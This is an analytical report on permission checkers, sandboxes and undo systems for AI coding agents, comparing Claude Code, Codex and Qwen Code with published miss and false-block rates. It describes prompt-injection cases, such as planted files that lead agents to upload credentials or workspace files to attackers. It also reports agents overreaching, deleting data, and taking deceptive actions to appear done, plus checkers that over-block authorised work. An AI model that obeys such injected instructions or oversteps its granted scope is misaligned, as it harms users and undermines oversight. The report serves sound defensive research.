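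The checker is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an order. Users can clear many blocks by replying in the conversation, but Anthropic requires them to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who approves a force-push must name the branch, because a force-push overwrites the branch's history on the server. The approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it applies to later ones too.

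The checker also enforces prohibitions that the user states in the conversation. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But it finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so it can miss the ban after the harness condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

In the March version of auto mode, repeated refusals ended a scripted run. The current version keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work. If the checker fails to return a decision, Claude Code treats that as a refusal.

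### What the checker sees

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent can't argue for approval, for instance by claiming that it owns a branch. It also removes tool outputs (web pages, files and command results), where attackers plant instructions. If a hostile file contains an instruction to send passwords to some address, the checker sees only the agent's attempt to send them, which doesn't fit the user's request.

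Removing the outputs also hides useful facts from the checker. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, nothing in the checker's input shows whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this drawback after trying alternatives. Adding the agent's commentary and the tool outputs made the checker worse on a set of real overreaching actions. Giving it the tool calls alone produced the fewest misses, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

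Anthropic has since given the checker selected facts. It reads the project's file of standing instructions and now sees whether an upload is going to a public or a private repository, since an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the harness looks up what unsaved work is there and passes that information to the checker.

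A separate scan checks what the agent reads. If a page or file seems to contain planted instructions, the scan adds a warning before the content reaches the agent.

Helper agents need extra checks. Inside a helper's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent requests would look authorised. The checker therefore reviews the assignment before the helper starts, and then each of the helper's actions. It also reviews the finished work, but by then it can only attach a warning to the helper's report.

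### How Codex's reviewer differs

Auto-review in Codex examines only requests to leave the sandbox, such as a request to reach a blocked website or edit a file outside the permitted folders. The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower task. It receives the user's messages and the main agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands, though it seldom does.

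OpenAI's reviewer therefore has more evidence about what a command will affect, but it also reads more text that an attacker or the agent it is judging may have written.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, the agent shouldn't review itself because training rewards it for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. When the reviewer refuses, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again.

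Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how a reviewer model reduces interruptions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. Across its internal use, OpenAI found that sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often.

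In a sample from March 2026, the reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. Its disagreements on the other 0.9% aren't necessarily mistakes, because people approve some dangerous requests.

OpenAI used invented cases to measure how often the reviewer missed actions it should have blocked. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test included those aimed at deleting or altering data. The reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because it rated the damage as too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed.

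These figures exclude the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin the project's own files. Trębacz and colleagues also report that their red-teamers, people and programs tasked with attacking the system, found commands that the reviewer wrongly approved. They don't present the reviewer as protection against a model that hides its aims.

### Two kinds of error

A checker's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it stops. Neither rate means much without the other, because a checker could get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything.

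Anthropic published both in March 2026. The legitimate actions came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The harmful ones were 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real tool calls | Misses, real overreach | Misses, invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

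The reasoning check reviews only the actions that the fast check has flagged, so it can release a flagged action but can't catch one that the fast check has allowed. Adding it therefore lowers false blocks and raises misses.

If ten of every 10,000 tool calls were harmful, the fast check alone would stop about nine of them, along with 850 legitimate calls. The two checks together would stop about eight of the ten and 40 legitimate calls. Adding the second check would let through about one more harmful call but avoid about 810 interruptions, which makes Anthropic's choice easy to understand. Even with both checks, five out of six refusals would be mistakes.

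At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the checker is effective. That may be right, but false blocks alone could produce a similar figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 calls, all legitimate, has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

The 17% is also imprecise, since it comes from about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The test omits overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic could include an action only if an employee had refused it or somebody had flagged it later.

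In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the checker treated that as consent to a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's instructions, but every change made the checker worse overall.

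Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been using bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Tests by outside red-teamers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

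According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is the better evidence, because the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the checker. Anthropic doesn't say how the number of false blocks changed, which matters because a checker can miss fewer attacks simply by blocking more actions.

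Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks intended to steal data, commit fraud or obtain login details. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

These results show little about how well auto mode's checker works, because recent Claude models resisted almost all of the same attacks without it. Only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, which has no checker. Codex's reviewer could have made more of a difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded in full-access mode. But switching from full access to Auto-review also restores the sandbox, and the test doesn't separate the sandbox's effect from the reviewer's.

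The comparison between the companies also has limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, which left out safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from the flagged sessions compared earlier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval, and manual approval looked worse at every level of severity. The sessions came from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

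The gap could come entirely from which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, with serious harm in 63 of each, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, harm appears in 6.3% of them. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more that looks odd, harm appears in 2.4%. These percentages match the published ones, even though the two modes are equally dangerous in this example.

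Users' choice of mode could distort the comparison too. If many people, like Kunsman at Gusto, keep manual approval for live infrastructure, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is riskier. Measuring harm as a share of all sessions in each mode would remove the first problem, but only assigning modes at random would remove this one.

### When nobody has stated the limit

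Results are much worse when a request leaves the agent to work out what it may change. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a stress test of 128 requests based on four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each request, they listed exactly which items the agent could change and placed similar items beside them that it had to leave alone. Some requests name the item, while others mention only that the user's stale jobs "could use attention".

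They ran the requests in Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a second model labeled each one by comparing it with the list. A person rechecked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%). Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which Claude Code doesn't send to the checker because users can inspect and reverse them later. That reasoning is weaker when a project file records the state of a live system, as in these tasks. The checker missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

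Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests in bypass mode. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks in bypass mode and 32.8% in auto mode, so the checker made little difference. When the request concerned a production or shared system, the checker mainly blocked more actions, whether or not they should have been blocked. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

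Ji and colleagues point out that these rates don't contradict the 17% that Anthropic measured on its employees' work. They designed every task to be close to the limit of what the user had allowed, and such cases are much rarer in ordinary work.

### Three products on the same tasks

In November 2026, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reused the 128 tasks with newer models to test Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar product from Alibaba's Qwen team. The researchers recorded each action that an agent submitted to its own product's checker, and labelled it out of scope if it would affect anything the task's list didn't permit.

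| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions at a reliably higher rate than authorised ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones. On these tasks, a refusal therefore gave almost no indication of whether the user had permitted the action.

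The table isn't a ranking of the products, since each checker judged different actions from a different agent. The decisions also varied between attempts. When the researchers resubmitted the 24 Claude Code actions unchanged, the checker missed 10 of them one time and 16 another.

When the researchers sent the recorded requests to a stronger model from each company, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models did better in OpenAI's own tests.

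For Claude Code, they dropped from 10 to 1 of 24, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning check, and Claude Code counts a missing answer as a block. On another set of 224 actions, all authorised, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The researchers then gave nine models the same checking procedure, in ten settings. The models missed between 29% and 87% of out-of-scope actions. Even the setting that best separated authorised from out-of-scope actions missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

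More context didn't solve the problem either. The average miss rate was 58% when the checker was given only the request and the tool calls, 62% when it was also given the tool outputs, and 59% when the researchers added facts such as who owned each item. However, false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5 missed fewer out-of-scope actions, but GPT-5.6 Luna missed more.

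### Stating the scope

The reason is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in what the user had written nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership, so a checker could have information showing that a file belongs to a colleague and still have no basis for blocking its deletion.

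So the researchers added a sentence to each request stating the missing limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to the user alex and to the login component. These sentences gave conditions rather than lists of permitted files. The researchers then had each product's checker judge the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
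|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell. Making a checker stricter or more lenient normally reduces one kind and increases the other, so the drop in both is good evidence that the checkers had lacked information. The drop in Codex's false blocks could still be due to chance (p = 0.057).

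Extra context became useful once the scope was explicit. Under the common procedure, stating the scope cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs cut it to 2%, and adding facts about each item cut it to 1%. The outputs mattered most for cancelling jobs, because the command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. With the scope stated, the checkers missed 60% of the wrong cancellations when the outputs were hidden and 4% when they were visible.

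This shows a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool outputs from its checker. Hiding them protects the checker from planted text, but leaves it unable to apply some rules even when the user has written them down. The study didn't include attacks on the checker, so it can't show which risk is greater.

Codex's remaining errors had a different source. Its reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and, separately, how much damage the action could do, and it can approve an unauthorised action if the risk seems low enough. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. To enforce the user's limits, a product would have to block unauthorised actions even when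 their risk is rated low.

Stating the scope had its largest effect before the checkers were involved. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, largely because its harness repeatedly blocked the agent's attempts to write notes to itself.

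### Why the miss rates differ so much

Models that check commands are good at catching plainly harmful ones, such as a command that uploads passwords to an unknown website. They are bad at catching commands that are wrong only because they cross a limit the user may never have stated. For example, a command that deletes a colleague's files looks exactly like one that deletes the user's own.

Anthropic's March results had suggested the same. Its checker missed 5.7% of made-up cases of data leaks, where the danger is mostly visible in the command. It missed 17% of real cases of overreach, where it also had to decide what the user had agreed to. Most AmPermBench tasks didn't state the limit the checker had to apply.

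These count as misses even though no checker could detect an unstated rule, because a checker could have blocked every deletion that the user hadn't spelled out. Without the missing information, though, a checker can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Claude Code's default rules lean towards blocking, which may be why its checker missed the fewest out-of-scope actions in the November study and blocked the most authorised ones.

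How much this matters in practice depends on how people write their requests. When the request named its target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code proposed one in 3% of cases. When the request covered a range of items without saying whose they were, Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed one in 31% of cases, and Codex in 75%. Nobody has published how many real requests resemble each type.

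For the branch clean-up, a user could write "delete only the server branches that I created and nobody has touched for six months". An organisation can set some limits for everyone. Anthropic lets administrators describe which repositories and services to trust and which environments to protect. Until they name the protected environments, the checker relies on a rule of thumb.

Real instructions will be less complete than those in the experiment, where the researchers wrote each statement from the answer key. They didn't test partial or mistaken statements, or measure how often an agent would have to question the user to get a good one. But Anthropic currently has auto mode encourage Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

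## Can damage be confined or undone?

A permission check happens before an action's effects are known, and often without information about what the user would allow. Developers can avoid some of these checks by letting an agent work freely where its mistakes can't spread or where somebody can reverse them. For example, deleting the wrong file matters much less if the agent is working on a copy.

### Prompts at the edge of a sandbox

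A sandbox for a coding agent usually limits access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox added to Claude Code in October 2025. Inside it, a command can change files only in the project folder. Network traffic must go through a proxy, a separate program that connects only to approved sites and prompts the user about new ones. The operating system applies these limits to every program the command starts, so an agent can't avoid them by wrapping a command in a script.

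The sandbox needs to limit both network access and where the agent can write files. With open network access, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's private login keys. If it could write anywhere, it could change system files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a permission prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%. In the earlier example of an hour's work with 30 prompts, the same cut would leave about five prompts and reduce the delay from 35 minutes to less than six. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies may have started from different baselines, since Claude Code asked before most commands at the time.

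OpenAI restricts its own staff's use of Codex to two sandbox settings, one that allows only reading and one that also allows writing in the workspace. Codex can connect to approved sites, can't connect to some others, such as Pastebin, where anyone can post text, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages. The company logs requests, approvals and blocked connections. When security software flags unusual activity, an AI agent uses these logs to work out what the user had asked for, and a human security team reviews its analysis. For users who get too many routine approval requests, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox's limits, for instance by adding a scratch folder.

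A sandbox works even when the user has asked for the harmful action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. A checker that compares actions with the user's request would flag little here, but a sandbox could have hidden the credentials or blocked the address.

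### Work that doesn't fit inside

Many ordinary commands need access that a sandbox denies. Betts and colleagues found that this was true even of basic builds and tests. Of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 41 involved a sandbox poorly suited to the work. Some of these sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or access to graphics processors.

When a command fails in the sandbox, many harnesses offer to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off, though they don't say how many users do this. The offers can also be hard to judge. In one of their experiments, Codex's sandbox blocked ordinary-looking commands that would secretly destroy files, and Codex then prompted the user for approval to run them outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not the files it would destroy.

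Agents may also respond badly when a restriction blocks a command. Cursor's agents often repeated the command without requesting more access, until the harness began showing them which restriction had caused the failure.

Stronger isolation creates other problems. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent out and left only the code it runs in the virtual machine. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity there. Administrators can review that activity only afterwards, by retrieving logs.

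### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox doesn't protect the project files that an agent is allowed to change. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's own file tools and its connections to external services run outside the sandbox.

Network limits have a similar gap because they usually allow access to a whole site. An agent that manages servers on Railway needs access to Railway, and a sandbox that lets it check a server's status may also let it send the kind of request that deleted PocketOS's database.

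A network filter that allows only approved sites can still let data out. Claude Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its filter allowed them. In an attack reported to the company, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude used the key to upload other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own key, and treats approving a site as permission to use everything the site can do.

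Developers can set narrower limits on what an agent may do. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox and sends Git requests through a proxy, which checks that the agent is pushing only to the branch chosen for the session. This check should block the deletion of the eleven old branches without needing a permission prompt. Cowork can let an agent read and write in a folder but not delete anything, although the agent could still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

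### Keeping changes provisional

The file system that Zhong and colleagues built, called YoloFS, deals with damage inside the boundary by holding an agent's changes in a staging area. They illustrate it with the earlier example of a project that depends on a malicious outside package:

1. The agent runs `cargo build`, and no prompt appears.
2. The package tries to read the user's private login key. YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular file, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. The user refuses.
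3. The package also tampers with a settings file. YoloFS puts the altered version in the staging area. Commands run by the agent see the altered version, but the real file stays the same.
4. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot (a record of the files at that moment) and shows the agent what changed and what the user refused.
5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different package.
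6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and can commit them to the real files, discard them or leave them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Going back to a snapshot preserves the abandoned work, so the user can still inspect it and the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake.

In YoloFS, the user can set a broad access rule for a folder and add exceptions as the agent needs them. Each rule can allow access, deny it, allow only reading, or require the user's approval, either for any access or only for writing. If nobody answers a request in time, YoloFS refuses it, so an agent working overnight would lose access to one file instead of waiting until morning.

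YoloFS currently runs only on Linux, but it adds little delay. In a test that included building the Linux kernel, it added 3.5 seconds, all spent committing more than 100,000 files at the end. The undo features in current products can cover much less. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's rewind command restores edits made with its own file tools but not changes made by shell commands, which agents often use to delete things.

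### Tests of YoloFS

To see whether agents could correct their own mistakes, Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a formatting tool also deleted documentation. Some commands were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose source code the agent couldn't see. Claude Code ran each task with and without YoloFS, and nobody told it to look for damage.

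Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it inspected the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes, but they stayed in the staging area, so all the real files were safe when the agent finished.

Claude Code missed the three cases where the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original. Claude saw the deletion and considered it normal. In the other two cases, commands overwrote settings files, and Claude thought this was an expected part of installing software or fixing a configuration.

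The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made an unexpected deletion easy to spot. In a large project, an agent might have to find the same deletion among hundreds of legitimate changes, so it would probably do worse than eight out of 11 in ordinary work.

A second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file or searching a folder. Some tasks involved files outside the project.

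| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Across 112 tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's interruptions from about 100 to about 45. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where prompts fell from 0.8 per task to none. Codex's sandbox interrupted people just as rarely, so YoloFS's advantage over it is that users can undo changes inside the project. The YoloFS count excludes the final review that every session needs before its changes take effect.

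### Which actions can be reversed

YoloFS can hold back a change to a file but can't recall an email. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

- **No effect:** the agent may act freely.
- **Restorable:** the user can put everything back exactly as it was, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The agent may act and then notify the user.
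- **Compensable:** a further step leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost. The agent should ask or stay within an approved budget.
- **Hard to recover:** recovery needs another person or an unpredictable amount of work. The agent should ask each time.
- **Irreversible:** nobody can recall the result or make up for it. The agent should never do this on its own initiative.

Their definitions would sort some common actions as follows:

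| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file after saving the old version | Restorable | The user can put the old version back |
| Deleting a test database that has a complete, separate backup | Restorable | The user can restore it without help |
| Deleting a database that only the hosting company can restore | Hard to recover | Recovery depends on someone else |
| Deleting a database that has no separate backup | Irreversible | No other copy exists |
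| Paying a shop that offers full refunds | Compensable | The user can get the money back |
| Emailing a customer | Irreversible | The customer may already have read it |
| Leaking a password | Irreversible | Changing it can't undo what an intruder has already seen |

The data lost in the PocketOS deletion turned out to be recoverable, but with difficulty. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, the hosting company, also kept disaster backups at another site, which customers couldn't restore themselves. But getting the data back didn't undo the disruption. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Even a reversible action may do serious harm before someone reverses it.

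Undoing an action can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's edit every time. Merging the versions instead kept the later edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs, but a person had to resolve changes to the same line. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit instead removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place.

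A tool's name often isn't enough to tell whether its action can be undone. Closing a browser tab, for example, can destroy unsaved text. In tests of five kinds of text field, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in an ordinary field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, and Sufi then checked a sample with AI help. The ratings Sufi approved matched the original labels for only 75 of 148 tools. Of the 203 tools labelled as able to change something, 115 were labelled irreversible. That share is compatible with Anthropic classing only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, because agents can have access to many such tools and seldom use them.

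Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo didn't reduce prompts when Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to recorded agent sessions. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that asked before every change. Their system also asked before some web visits, because a web address can carry private data to an outsider. Few of the changes in these runs seem to have been reversible, so the result may not apply to coding agents, which mostly edit files.

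### Delaying what can't be undone

A system can still delay an action that it cannot undo. In the simplest version, the agent drafts an email and a person sends it. The message is harmless until then, and the agent can move on to other work.

With a holding period, by contrast, the action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it in time. Railway's website already had a 48-hour wait before deletions became final, but the interface for programs, which the PocketOS agent used, carried them out immediately. Railway has since applied the wait to both.

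A holding period helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the period ends. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports that recorded whether users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately and 10% noticed later. The other 8% were unaware of it, typically because an attacker had quietly stolen credentials, which a holding period for deletions would not prevent.

A holding period also covers only the kinds of deletion it was built for. In May 2026, Railway customer docrocket-mad posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asking for help after a database command erased a business's bookings and financial records. The post doesn't say whether an agent ran the command. Railway's protection against deleted volumes didn't apply because the database's storage volume was still there. The customer had set up no backups, and the reply on Railway's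 forum said the company couldn't reverse the command.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays the effects of a whole task. The system makes file changes in a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox, and tracks which information went into each of them. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and write a Slack message. Each step looks reasonable, but Cordon can detect that the message draws on the secret and block it before it is sent.

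Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a prohibited action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time and detected another five too late. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so this result doesn't show how it would handle risks nobody anticipated.

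Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it. However, the wait may matter more than the running time. A Slack message about an outage is much less useful if it reaches the engineers only after the agent has finished its report. Delay can also stop the work. An agent planning a trip may need a flight's confirmed arrival time before it can book a taxi, and it can't get that while the flight booking is held in an outbox. Releasing actions one at a time avoids this problem, but the user must again make decisions during the task.

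Once an action leaves the outbox, Cordon can record it and help with repairs but can't undo it. Few systems offer even that much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back mistakes. Methods for undoing effects outside the system, such as payments, were even rarer.

### One review at the end

Staging replaces many small decisions with one large one, which could bring back approval fatigue in another form. But people may decide better at the end, because they see what happened to their files instead of having to predict what a command will do. YoloFS shows only the net result, so they don't have to review files that the agent created and later deleted. People may also pay more attention to an occasional, meaningful decision, as Claude Code users seem to do with plans.

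A long session can produce more changes than anyone will read. The Linux kernel test ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. Most were presumably copied or generated automatically, but a harmful change could be among them. Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied commented on a smaller share of the code as its volume grew.

The agent's own corrections also affect which damage is left for a person to find. In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Code removed the obviously wrong changes and left the three that looked like part of the job. A reviewer would have to notice that a normal-looking deployment had deleted the original source code, a deletion the agent had seen and accepted.

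Reviewing changes only after the work is finished also puts pressure on people to accept them. YoloFS lets the user commit the session's changes, discard them or leave them staged. Someone who finds one bad deletion after six hours of useful work would have to send the agent back to fix it or give up the rest. Zhong and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their experiments show that staging lets people reject a harmful change, but not how often they would.

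## How does the risk grow as more agents run?

Every check on an agent lets some harmful actions through, and staging helps only if somebody spots the damage. For one agent on one task, the remaining risk can be too small to worry about. When a company runs a hundred agents every day, a rare failure has many more chances to happen, and the agents may also make the same mistake at the same time.

### Adding up small risks

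Let p be the chance that an action proposed by an agent is harmful, and m the miss rate of whatever checks it. The chance that an action is harmful and also gets through is pm. If actions are independent, the chance that none of n actions does this is (1 − pm)^n. The chance of at least one undetected harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − pm)^n

We assume p is 1 in 10,000 because we can't calculate a rate from public incident reports. For m, we use the miss rates from Anthropic's experiment, 11% for the checker and 86.4% for the testers.

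| Actions | Miss rate 11% | Miss rate 86.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 57.9% |
| 100,000 | 66.7% | Over 99.9% |

A hundred agents that take 1,000 actions each take 100,000 actions in total, which is the bottom row of the table. At that scale, the expected number of undetected harmful actions, *n* × *p* × *m*, is a more useful measure. It is about 1.1 with the checker and 8.6 with the testers.

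The formula uses the same p for every action, but p depends on the task. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, found in a June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. A team that gives its agents harder work as it comes to trust them will therefore raise p, even if it changes no settings. The formula also ignores severity, since it counts a lost scratch file and a lost database as one harmful action each.

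### How much extra activity a better check can offset

A better check encourages people to run more agents for longer. Suppose the miss rate falls from m to m′ while the number of actions rises from n to n′. If p stays the same, the expected number of undetected harmful actions falls only if n′m′ < nm, or

n′/n < m/m′

Activity can grow by any factor smaller than the ratio of the old miss rate to the new one. Starting from the testers' 86.4%, three measured miss rates for Claude Code's checker give very different limits:

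| New miss rate | What the checker was judging | Break-even growth in activity |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | The dangerous commands shown to testers | 7.9 times |
| 17% | Real overreach at Anthropic | 5.1 times |
| 54% | Out-of-scope actions on deliberately unclear requests | 1.6 times |

Only the first row compares people and the checker on the same commands. The testers didn't see the actions behind the other two rows, so they might have missed more or fewer than 86.4% of them. The 54% figure also comes from only 24 actions.

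The starting point matters as much. Someone who used bypass mode had a miss rate of 100%, so the three limits rise to 9.1, 5.9 and 1.9. A careful reviewer has much less room. The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment missed 40.4% of the overreach. If they handed over to a checker that missed 54%, total harm would rise unless activity fell by a quarter. (That comparison mixes test sets too.)

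Anthropic reports 25% more pull requests, an increase below every limit in the table, but a pull request can take ten actions or a thousand. The company also says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. A ninefold increase in actions would exceed even the limit of 7.9, but neither figure is a count of actions, so the net effect on total harm is unknown.

### When agents fail together

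So far the calculation has assumed that one agent's failure makes another's no more likely. Take N agents that each have a probability q of causing an accident on a given day, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The expected number of accidents is Nq, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number swings around that average, is

Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

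With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is about 11 times what it would be if the agents were independent.

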